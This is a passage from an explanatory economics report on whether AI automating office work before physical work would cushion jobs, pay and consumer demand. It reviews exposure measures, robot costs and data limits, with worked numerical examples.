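# If AI automates office work before physical work: effects on jobs, pay and consumer demand

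## The argument and the concepts it uses

Generative AI is software that learns from very large collections of human work and produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It can already do many everyday office tasks, such as drafting reports, writing programs and answering customers. Machines that can repair a boiler, clean a hotel room or lift a patient out of bed are spreading far more slowly. Economists and technologists disagree about how this difference in timing would affect jobs, pay and consumer demand if AI replaced large numbers of office workers.

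The cushioning argument holds that total income would fall less if AI automated office work years before physical work than if it automated both at once. Builders, cooks and care workers would keep earning and spending during those years, and their employers could hire some of the people leaving office jobs. In this report, knowledge work means jobs whose product is mainly information or decisions, and physical and in-person work means all other jobs. The delay is the time between large-scale automation of knowledge work and that of physical and in-person work. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and figures are for that country unless the text names another.

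### Four claims

The argument consists of four claims, any of which could be false:

1. AI automates knowledge work first.
2. Machines take over physical and in-person work only after a delay.
3. During the delay, physical and in-person jobs keep paying, and they take in displaced knowledge workers.
4. Total spending in the economy therefore holds up.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) separate intelligence tasks, which a person could do remotely, from physical tasks, which need someone on the spot. They argue that firms automate intelligence tasks first because the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of physical equipment, and that human labour moves towards physical tasks as a result. Holden Karnofsky had earlier listed, on the blog Cold Takes, some kinds of work that people would probably keep, including caregiving,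 where people want contact with another human, and intricate work that suits human hands. He thought, as an impression, that AI software was improving faster than robot hardware. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is less sure that physical jobs come last, and thinks trucking and warehousing deserve much more worry than they get.

Office work could be automated two years before physical work or twenty, but a laid-off accountant could retrain and build a new career only if the delay were the longer one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts that moving into physical jobs may buy some time but doubts that it will buy much. He says that machines already do a lot of factory work and will soon do much of the driving, and that powerful AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them.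 He adds that even a shock confined to cognitive work would be larger and faster than any before it.

Re-employment in physical work requires both that those jobs remain and that laid-off office workers can move into them. Plumbers may keep their jobs and their pay even if no laid-off accountant ever becomes a plumber. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In the model, workers whose cognitive jobs disappear must search for work elsewhere and may struggle to change occupation, for example from software engineer to electrician. Its three scenarios show the effects on pay and unemployment. The model has no advances in robotics, so it assumes that physical work is automated later than office work. It also leaves out the possibility that lost jobs reduce spending and so lead to further job losses, so it cannot test the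 argument's last claim.

That last claim depends on the causal link implied by "therefore". Spending might hold up for reasons unrelated to plumbers or care workers, for instance because technology companies are investing heavily in data centres. The economy would then have escaped a slump, but the delay would be only a small part of the reason. Physical jobs might also absorb many displaced workers, but at pay so much lower that household spending still drops.

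### The opposite reading

Automating office work first can also look especially dangerous. Knowledge workers are numerous and on average well paid, and if a large part of consumer spending depends on them, the economy would lose its best customers first. The best-known version of this argument is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay by an investment research firm, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the US stock market has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. Fortune (2026) reported that it gripped Wall Street for a week.

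In the story, firms lay off white-collar staff and put part of the savings into AI. The former staff spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and protect their margins with more AI and more lay-offs. The displaced workers do find jobs, but a product manager on $180,000 a year, for example, becomes an Uber driver on $45,000. Many thousands make similar moves, and the extra supply of labour pushes down pay for the people who were already driving, delivering and serving. Absorption, which the cushioning argument counts as a benefit, therefore spreads the damage to jobs that AI has not automated. Self-driving vehicles then start to remove those jobs as well.

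CitriniResearch says white-collar workers make up 50 percent of employment and account for roughly 75 percent of discretionary consumer spending (spending beyond necessities), but it gives no source for either number. Even if the second number is right, it covers only discretionary spending, and workers who lose half their pay still buy some things. Household data can show how far they cut back, but the essay does not try to estimate this.

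Both readings accept that AI will automate knowledge work before physical work. They disagree about what happens to pay in the remaining jobs and about how households and firms then spend.

### Tasks, exposure and jobs

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. In work described by the Minneapolis Fed, the economists Freund and Mann treat a job as a bundle of tasks and a worker as a bundle of skills. A bookkeeper, for example, might spend eight hours of a 40-hour week on each of five tasks: entering invoices, matching payments to bank statements, preparing tax returns, chasing missing receipts and advising clients.

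Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper's job has five tasks and AI can do or speed up three of them (the invoices, the bank statements and the tax returns), the job's exposure is 60 percent. Exposure doesn't measure whether the bookkeeper's employer has bought the software or what the employer would do with it.

Augmentation means using AI to make a worker more productive at a task the worker still does. Suppose AI software drafts each tax return and a bookkeeper corrects and signs it, which cuts the time spent on returns from eight hours a week to six. The bookkeeper still does the returns but works a third faster. If the software entered all the invoices with nobody involved, it would be automating that task.

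Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do its tasks. Suppose a firm has 200 clients and ten bookkeepers, who can each serve 20. Software that handles the invoices saves each bookkeeper eight hours a week, enough to serve 25 clients, so the firm now needs only eight bookkeepers. It lays one off and does not replace another who retires. Displacement is two jobs, or 20 percent. The unfilled post counts as much as the lay-off, although the person who loses out is a trainee the firm would have hired, not an existing employee.

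The same software could also displace nobody if it lets the firm lower its fees and the lower fees bring in 50 more clients, enough to give all ten bookkeepers a full week's work again. Imas makes the general point that fully automating a task can lead either to more hiring and higher wages in an occupation or to lay-offs, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls and how many tasks the job contains. Augmentation can also lead to job losses. If each of ten bookkeepers saves two hours a week, the savings add up to half a full-time job, which the firm may decide to cut.

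*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses "displacement" to mean that tasks move from workers to capital (machines and software). Its model keeps the total number of people at work fixed, so displacement in this sense can be large even when nobody is out of work.

### Income and spending

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues use the conventional US value of 60 percent, which means that out of every $100 of income, workers receive $60 and owners receive $40. Suppose AI raises total income to $110 and the extra $10 all goes to owners. Workers still receive $60, but the labour share drops to about 55 percent. The labour share can therefore fall without workers having less to spend.

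The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the amount by which a household changes its spending for each dollar its income rises or falls. A household that loses $1,000 a month and spends $600 less has an MPC of 0.6. It covers the other $400 by saving less, drawing on savings or borrowing. MPCs differ between households. Someone with a year's salary in the bank may at first cut spending less than someone with no savings who loses the same amount of pay.

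An invented example puts rough numbers on the dispute. Suppose ten knowledge workers earning $90,000 a year lose their jobs. Six find physical or in-person work at $50,000 and four find nothing, so their combined pay drops from $900,000 to $300,000. Suppose also that competition from the newcomers cuts pay by 1 percent for 200 people who already do such work at $50,000, which takes away another $100,000. If everyone has an MPC of 0.6, household spending falls by $420,000. It would have fallen by $540,000 if none of the ten had found work and other pay had not changed, so re-employment reduces the fall by $120,000, or a little over a fifth. Modest changes to the numbers can reverse this result. If competition cut the pay of the 200 by 3 percent, spending would fall by as much as with no re-employment, and with a larger cut it would fall by more.

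The sum also leaves out the employers, who no longer pay those ten salaries and can use the money for something else. The argument therefore ends with aggregate demand, which is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. In an economy of $100, households might spend $68, firms $18 on investment and government $17, while purchases from abroad exceed sales to foreigners by $3. If households spend $4 less and firms invest $4 more in data centres, aggregate demand is still $100.

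Citadel Securities, a trading firm, used this accounting against the CitriniResearch story. Measured output cannot keep rising while total spending on it collapses, because the two are the same sum counted in two ways. For AI to cause a lasting contraction, labour income must fall and investment, government support and foreign demand must all fail to make up for it. The accounting is right, but it allows for a slump in which output and spending fall together. It also cannot show that firms or governments would spend more when households spend less.

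### How large the two groups are

Korinek and colleagues define knowledge work broadly, and by their definition it made up 62.4 percent of US employment in 2025. They count 12 of the 22 major groups in the official occupational classification as cognitive, covering management, professional, sales and office jobs. The share was almost the same in the third quarter of 2026, at 62.6 percent (102.1 million of 163.0 million employed people), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

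| Occupations, third quarter of 2026 | Employed (millions) | Share of employment | Group on the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 31.3 | 19.2% | Knowledge work |
| Professional and related | 40.3 | 24.7% | Knowledge work |
| Sales | 14.2 | 8.7% | Knowledge work |
| Office and administrative support | 16.2 | 10.0% | Knowledge work |
| Service (care support, food, cleaning, security) | 26.8 | 16.4% | Physical and in-person |
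| Construction, repair, farming | 14.1 | 8.6% | Physical and in-person |
| Production and transport | 20.1 | 12.3% | Physical and in-person |

If the unaffected jobs are only those in the last three rows, they make up 37 percent of employment, a rather narrow base for an economy. But the groups are divided by job title, which is a poor guide to whether the work must be done in person. The professional row includes registered nurses and schoolteachers, and the sales row includes cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* implies that about 3.5 million people were employed as registered nurses, 3.5 million as elementary and middle school teachers, 2.7 million as retail salespersons and 2.5 million as cashiers. Moving these four occupations out of knowledge work would alone reduce its share of employment to about 55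 percent. Some 950,000 couriers and messengers also count as office and administrative support, and 810,000 farmers and ranchers count as managers, while medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, are grouped with care workers.

Kording and Marinescu count work as physical if it has to happen in person, so surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching are physical, however much thought they take. If all health practitioners, educators and sales staff were moved to the physical and in-person category, that category would grow to 58 percent of employment and knowledge work would shrink to 42 percent. This reclassification is too broad in places, since many sales staff work entirely by phone and screen. Korinek and colleagues themselves call any two-way split a simplification.

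Counting nurses as in-person workers adds more than three million salaries to the income that would continue through the delay. It adds far fewer openings for displaced office workers, who cannot take a nursing job without years of training and a licence. The rest of this report uses the broad definition by default because the most detailed scenarios use it, but it probably understates how many jobs have some physical or face-to-face protection.

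This report covers the steps of the argument in order. It starts with which jobs are most exposed to generative AI and why physical and in-person work takes longer to automate, then uses employment data up to late 2026 as a first check on whether displacement has begun. It next covers the openings and pay that displaced office workers could find elsewhere, how lost office pay affects household spending, and how lower wage income could grow into an economy-wide slump. It ends with the forces that could keep total spending up and the difference that a shorter or longer delay before physical work is automated would make.

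## Which jobs are most exposed to generative AI, and how this is measured

Researchers measure exposure to generative AI in two main ways. Some rate each task in a job by what AI could do, and others use records of AI use to see which tasks people already give it. Both methods rate knowledge work as much more exposed than physical and in-person work, but scores based on usage records are much lower.

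### Rating tasks by what AI could do

Many later studies build on the US ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers started with O*NET, a government database that splits 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time a worker needs by at least half without lowering quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice the AI's help or would not mind it.

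A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, as with translating a text. It scores 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built around the model, for example to search a company's own files. The lower score allows for the investment needed to build that software. A task scores 0 if neither could halve the time, as with repairing a faulty product on a production line, where most of the work is manual. A job's exposure is the weighted average of its task scores, and tasks that O*NET lists as core to the job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

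Human raters gave the average occupation an exposure score of 0.30, which counts tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself in full and tasks that need extra software as half. The average is 0.14 if only the first group counts and 0.46 if both count in full. About 80 percent of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. Jobs that take at most three months to learn, such as dishwashing, averaged 0.06, while jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47. The raters found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and power-line installers. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship averaged 0.04 and had a median income of about $56,000, so some of the least exposed jobs pay fairly well but take years to enter.

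The scores depend on the judgement of people who mostly did not do the jobs they were rating. GPT-4 rated the same tasks and agreed with the human label about two-thirds of the time on the main measure. Barbers scored as fairly exposed, an odd result that Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. The raters had to imagine a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Today's models have neither limit, so the 2023 scores probably understate what AI can now speed up.

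### Two jobs scored by hand

According to O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, bookkeeping clerks compute, classify and record figures to keep financial records complete. The table lists four of their tasks, taken from the College Board's careers page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, alongside four invented tasks for a heating repairer. The weights and scores are illustrative and follow the 2023 rules.

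| Job | Task | Weight | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | Record and analyse data in accounting software | 2 | 0.5 | The AI needs a link to the accounts |
| Bookkeeping clerk | Check figures and postings for errors | 2 | 0.5 | The AI needs a link to the accounts |
| Bookkeeping clerk | Comply with laws and company policies | 2 | 0 | A constant duty, with no clear time to halve |
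| Bookkeeping clerk | Do calculations and produce documents | 2 | 1 | A chatbot can do most of it alone |
| Heating repairer | Find the fault in a boiler | 2 | 0 | Needs someone on site with instruments |
| Heating repairer | Replace the broken part | 2 | 0 | Needs hands |
| Heating repairer | Test the boiler | 2 | 0 | Needs someone on site |
| Heating repairer | Write the estimate and the invoice | 1 | 1 | A chatbot can do most of it alone |

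The clerk's weighted points add up to 4 out of a possible 8, an exposure of 0.50. The repairer gets 1 out of 7, or 0.14. But another rater might decide that software that reads fault codes and manuals would halve the time needed to find the fault. That task would then score 0.5. The repairer's exposure would double to 0.29, about the average for all occupations, even though someone would still have to drive to the house and fit the part.

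### Records of what people use AI for

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, combined the 2023 ratings with records of how people use the company's AI model, Claude. A task counts only if the earlier raters thought AI could speed it up and the records show enough work-related use. It gets full weight where users hand over the whole task and half weight where the AI assists them. A job's score, called observed exposure, also depends on how much working time each task takes. Suppose a clerk spends 30 percent of the week checking figures, which users hand over completely, and 20 percent on documents, which users only get help with. If Claude does none of the clerk's other work, observed exposure is 0.30 plus half of 0.20, or 0.40.

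Using data from late 2025, Korinek and colleagues calculated that these scores averaged 0.22 for knowledge work, 0.01 for all other work and 0.14 overall. Computer programmers had the highest score, 0.75, and data-entry staff scored 0.67. About 30 percent of workers were in jobs that scored zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

People use AI for far fewer work tasks than the ratings suggest they could. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. The 2023 raters scored authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic's researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Anthropic gives legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks as possible reasons for the gap.

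The gap between 0.22 and 0.01 is real, but it concerns only software that works with language and code. Chatbot records don't capture physical work done by robots. The records also come from one company, whose product is especially popular for programming. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that several clerical occupations rank low on current use but high on potential exposure. For those jobs, a low usage score may only mean that employers have not started using AI yet.

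Usage data seem to add some information. When observed exposure is 10 percentage points higher, official US projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034 are 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This is weak support because the difference is small and the comparison is between an estimate and a forecast.

The ranking of jobs by exposure is more reliable than the size of their scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 tasks on features such as how much training data exists and how much tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) the task needs. Management, science and engineering scored highest for exposure, and maintenance, farming and construction scored lowest.

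### Exposure to robots

A job that scores low on exposure to generative AI can still be exposed to robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built an index of exposure to robots for 774 US occupations in *How exposed is work to robotics?*. They used 78 academic, industry and standards documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over ground and planning a route. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as manual dexterity or speaking. They averaged 20 ratings for each pair.

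Adding up the scores for an ability across all 16 capabilities gives its relatedness to robotics, R. The exposure of an occupation is the average R of the abilities it uses, weighted by how important each ability is to the job and how high a level the job demands:

exposure = Σ (R × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

Suppose R is 10 for manual dexterity and 3 for speaking, and a job uses only these two. If dexterity has three times the weight of speaking, the job's exposure is (3 × 10 + 1 × 3) ÷ 4, or 8.25. If the weights are swapped, it is 4.75. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.

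Pile-driver operators were the most exposed, followed closely by truck drivers and logging workers. Language lecturers and telemarketers were the least exposed. Exposure was higher in low-paid work, averaging 0.23 in the worst-paid twentieth of occupations and −0.65 in the best-paid twentieth. Across 22 broad job families, the ranking was almost the reverse of a ranking of exposure to language AI, with a correlation of −0.93.

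| Job family | Robot exposure | Language AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

The cushioning argument is weakest for the jobs in the top two rows. Builders and drivers would keep earning while AI automated office work, but their jobs are among the most exposed if capable robots follow. Care work looks safer, with average or slightly below-average exposure to robots and below-average exposure to language AI.

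Much of this exposure depends on robots becoming good at handling objects. Removing any one capability from the index barely changes the ranking, because related capabilities can substitute for it. Removing all four manipulation capabilities together (grasping, turning objects in the hand, using tools, and handling soft or awkward things) changes the ranking substantially. Together they contribute 2.5 times as much as they do separately. Difficulty with manipulation is also one of the main reasons robots lag behind office software.

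The index ranks jobs by how much they have in common with what robots might do, but it doesn't estimate when robots will do it. Sartor and colleagues describe it as an upper bound because it assumes that robots will become as capable as promised and ignores cost, safety rules and what today's machines can do. The top 20 jobs include airline pilots and people who sew by hand.

### A reversal of the older pattern

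For most of the industrial era, machines mainly replaced manual work. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes how Liu, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller traced this pattern through patents from 1850 to 2024. They used a language model to write task descriptions for the jobs in the US census, then compared them with each decade's patent texts. A task counted as exposed when its description closely matched a patented technology.

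Manual tasks were by far the most exposed to new technology from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. Computers began to raise the exposure of cognitive tasks around the middle of the twentieth century, but manual tasks remained more exposed overall. Over the twentieth century, new technology generally favoured jobs, including clerical ones, that paid more, required more education or employed more women, while trade jobs in transport and manufacturing lost out.

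The researchers then used a model to simulate AI's effects over the next five to ten years, and the pattern reversed. Demand fell for clerical, technical and managerial jobs relative to others, and it fell most for jobs that need an average amount of education. This is a projection from past relationships, and it describes shares of employment rather than numbers of jobs. Physical jobs could make up a larger share just because office jobs had disappeared, with no additional openings for displaced office workers.

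The reversal also shows how quickly a risk score can become outdated. In 2017 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk. They rated low-paid jobs as the most vulnerable, and thought that creative work, social skills and handling objects in untidy surroundings would hold automation back. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares those scores with newer ones that other researchers based on use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Writing, programming, sales and customer service score high on the new measure, although Frey and Osborne had classed many of these jobs as relatively safe.

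Broady and colleagues then examined employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. Both rose in occupations with high AI scores. Occupations with a high or moderate risk on the older computerisation scores had weaker employment than low-risk ones, though their pay also rose. The old pattern still held in these figures. But the period includes the pandemic, which hit in-person jobs hard, and ChatGPT was released only in late 2022. Payroll records that run into 2026 are a better test of whether the reversal has begun.

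### What exposed workers earn

In the months before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47 percent more on average than those with none, according to Anthropic. They were also nearly four times as likely to hold a graduate degree, and more likely to be women.

But this average includes many people on modest pay. Customer service representatives rank just behind programmers in observed exposure. In the 2023 ratings, occupations that typically require some college but no degree scored 0.39, about twice the score of those that require only a high school diploma, even though their median income was lower ($41,000 compared with $45,000). The *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks Career Guide* lists the official median wage for bookkeeping clerks as $50,670 in May 2025.

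*On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, classed a household as lower-income if its total income was less than 80 percent of the area median, and a worker as highly exposed if their job was in the top quarter of occupations for AI exposure. Of 30.6 million highly exposed workers in 2023, more than 6 million, or one in five, lived in lower-income households. Half of those 6 million worked in office and administrative support, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers. Secretaries, receptionists and office clerks were the most common jobs in that group.

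Workers in lower-income households are still less exposed than others. About one in eight of these 48.9 million workers was highly exposed, compared with more than one in six of all workers. Earnings within the exposed lower-income group ranged from under $14,000 a year for cashiers to almost $53,000 for software developers. Who counts as exposed depends on the method, and cashiers are included here because this measure rates broad activities such as processing information.

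The effect on pay and consumer spending depends heavily on whether AI displaces clerks or managers first, which an average exposure score cannot show. The product manager in the CitriniResearch story, who earned $180,000, would lose most of that income by becoming a driver. A bookkeeping clerk who found a physical job at $50,000 would lose almost no pay, but might have little to live on while looking for it.

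### Why exposure need not mean job loss

Whether a firm keeps its staff when AI makes them more productive depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity sold divided by the percentage fall in price. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine workers. It has to hire if a lower price brings in more than ten times as many orders.

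A smaller change shows where the balance lies. Suppose AI lets each of 100 bookkeepers do 25 percent more work, wages are the only cost, and the firm passes on the whole saving. The price falls by 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1, spending on bookkeeping stays the same, customers buy 25 percent more of it, and all 100 keep their jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5 the firm needs about 89 bookkeepers, and with an elasticity of 2 it needs 125. (Here the elasticity stays constant as the price falls, so the number of jobs is 100 × 1.25 raised to the power of the elasticity minus one.)

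Both assumptions about the price are favourable to the workers. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall, customers have no reason to buy more, and the firm needs only 80 bookkeepers. The calculation also assumes that customers have as much money as before. This assumption is reasonable when AI changes one occupation, but much less so if AI cuts the pay of millions of office workers at once.

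The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas draws on a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. Suppose a clerk has eight hours for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Four hours on each gives an output of 4 × 4, or 16. If software takes over one task, the clerk can spend all eight hours on the other, raising its quality to 8. Total output then rises as long as the software's quality is above 2, half what the clerk achieved on that task. In that case automation makes the clerk more valuable, and pay may rise.

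This protection weakens as the remaining tasks disappear. An employer that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay a worker to do the other nineteen, but automating the last one saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to invest in automation when a job has few tasks left. This is why Imas worries more about long-haul truckers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things, even though an exposure index would rank consultants as more exposed.

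Evidence from earlier technologies fits this account. In the patent study, greater exposure generally reduced an occupation's employment growth from 1910 onwards, but exposure limited to a few tasks increased it, because workers could concentrate on the others. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that employers' demand for labour fell in more exposed tasks. They argue that when only some of their tasks are exposed, workers can offset the loss by shifting effort to the others. Most of that period was before generative AI, which can affect many tasks in the same office job at once.

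Exposure scores also provide little information about how often AI does a task well enough. Sartor and colleagues cite tests by Mertens and colleagues (2026), who asked experienced workers to judge answers from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. The tests combined the share of tasks where AI could save time with the share of answers that workers found at least minimally acceptable. By this measure, models could complete 52 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs without human edits, and 12 percent in construction. The gap between the two shares was largest in legal work, where AI looked useful for 85 percent of tasks but workers accepted only half of its answers. The best models in late 2025 succeeded about 70 percent of the time across all tested tasks.

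A piece of office work usually contains several tasks, and an error in one can spoil the rest. If a model has a 70 percent chance of getting each of three tasks right, regardless of how it does on the others, it gets all three right only about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the employer still needs someone to find and correct the errors.

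## Why physical and in-person work takes longer to automate

The length of the delay in automating physical and in-person work depends on obstacles such as the difficulty of gripping objects, the price of equipment and customers' preference for human workers. Looking after a frail person at home involves nearly all of these obstacles, so it should take longer to automate than moving crates around a warehouse, which involves few of them.

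### Skills that people find easy

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had worked on sight, balance and grip for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only recently, so people use the older skills without noticing how hard they are. A plumber can feel for a nut behind a boiler and tighten it without stripping the thread, but could not write down the forces involved, so a programmer cannot turn them into instructions.

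Frey and Osborne listed similar problems in 2017: cluttered places, oddly shaped objects and recovery from mistakes. Broady and colleagues argue that robots have since partly overcome these problems. Newer machines combine cameras with touch sensors. In a demonstration, Atlas, a humanoid (human-shaped) robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, recovered after dropping an object, without having been trained separately for each task. But Sartor and colleagues write that humanoids have not yet been shown to be capable of meaningful handling work.

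Moravec's paradox describes a general pattern, and driving is a partial exception. A self-driving car has to see and move, but it is meant to avoid touching things, whereas plumbers, cooks and nurses touch things all day. Small errors of force or position matter most at the moment of contact.

### Little data on physical action

Modern AI learns from examples, so it doesn't need written instructions. Language models could learn from the huge amount of text that people had put online over decades for other reasons. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how people handle objects, such as how hard their fingers press or when an object starts to slip.

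Far less data is available for training robots than for training language models, as a rough comparison shows. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or some 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read that much. The US company Agility Robotics has logged a little over 65,000 operating hours with its humanoid robot, Digit, across all its customer sites, as Crowe reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). That is less than a ten-thousandth of the reading time, and much of it consists of the same few movements. An hour of reading and an hour of lifting are not really equivalent, but no reasonable adjustment for the difference would close the gap.

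Robot companies have three main ways to get more data. Staff can steer robots by remote control, but this takes an hour of labour for every hour of data. Film of people doing chores is cheaper but does not record force. Simulations are cheaper still, but they tend to get friction and soft materials wrong.

More data seems to help a great deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test by the US company Figure, whose humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but such a large difference suggests that the shortage of data is a constraint and that money can ease it.

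### Mistakes in unpredictable places

A robot that fails at 44 percent of household chores is far from employable, and even much lower error rates cause trouble because physical mistakes can do harm before anyone can correct them. A dropped crate blocks an aisle immediately, and a dropped patient may never recover, whereas a reader can catch an error in a draft report.

The humanoid robot Digit is about 98 percent accurate at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). At that rate, a robot moving 60 crates an hour would fail slightly more than once an hour, and someone would have to be near enough to help.

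A short trial cannot show that a machine is reliable enough to leave alone. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a Chinese factory robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. When there are no failures in n attempts, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is about one in 760. At the robot's pace of 285 tasks an hour, the result is still consistent with a failure every two hours and 40 minutes.

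Robots work reliably in factories partly because factories are set up to be predictable. Parts arrive in the same position, the floor is flat, and people keep out of the way. Earlier industrial robots were so large and fast that employers typically had to fence them off from workers, as O'Brien notes in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street* (2026). A family cannot arrange its home like a factory, and a care robot has to work close to the person it helps.

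### What a robot costs per hour

An employer can give 10,000 staff access to an AI assistant within days, although it pays for computing whenever they use it. Ten thousand robots need 10,000 sets of motors, joints and batteries, and people to install and repair them. Sartor and colleagues point out that the hardware is often not the main expense, and that installation and the skill needed to program and maintain the machine are also major barriers. According to Sellers (2026) in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, Agility charges employers about $500,000 just to test its Digit robot in their own buildings.

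The newest Digit is a useful example because Agility had to publish its planning figures before it joined the stock market. Crowe lists a purchase price of about $200,000, a $20,000 installation fee and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, over a life of five years. The total is $400,000, or $80,000 a year. The cost of getting an hour's worth of human work from the robot is:

cost per worker-hour = total cost ÷ (years of life × useful hours a year × pace relative to a worker)

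If Digit works 20 hours a day all year (7,300 hours) at a person's pace, it costs about $11 an hour. Agility compares its robot with a warehouse worker who costs $30.50 an hour, including benefits and other employment costs, so Digit looks much cheaper. The table shows the cost under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost per worker-hour |
|---|---|
| $200,000 robot, five-year life, 20 hours a day, a person's pace | $11 |
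| Same, but the robot costs $30,000 | $6 |
| Same as the first row, but it lasts three years | $15 |
| Same as the first row, but it works one shift (2,000 hours a year) | $40 |
| Same as the first row, but it works at a fifth of a person's pace | $55 |
| A fifth of a person's pace and a price of $30,000 | $32 |

Whether a robot is cheaper than a person depends on how much work it does. Cutting the purchase price by 85 percent does not make a slow robot cheaper than a person, because installation and upkeep cost the same as before. If Digit costs $80,000 a year, it has to do about 2,600 hours' worth of human work in that time to break even, which is the output of 1.3 full-time employees. If one person looks after five robots, that adds about $6 an hour to the cost of each, so each has to do even more work to break even.

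Both the hours and the pace are doubtful. The investment-research firm Sacra reports that Digit does two to three hours of heavy work before it recharges. To work 20 hours a day, it would have to recharge in about half an hour each time and never wait for work or repairs.

Neither Agility nor GXO has published how many crates each robot moves in an hour. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese technology news site, estimates the pace from the public total. Digit moved 100,000 crates at GXO's Georgia warehouse in about 17 months, or about 196 a day across the site. A practised worker can move that many in one shift. The average includes the start-up period and perhaps days when the robots had little to do, so it may understate what Digit can do. But GXO's chief executive says the company has yet to earn a return on its humanoids and expects one in a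 couple of years, which is consistent with the robots still being too slow or too often idle.

### Licences, liability and customers who want a person

Every US state licenses nurses, and most license electricians and plumbers. These rules require a qualified person to do the work or take responsibility for it, however capable a machine is. If an electrician still has to visit the house, a robot saves the firm an assistant's pay at most. Law and accountancy require licences too, so licensing delays the automation of physical work more than that of office work only where physical jobs have stricter rules.

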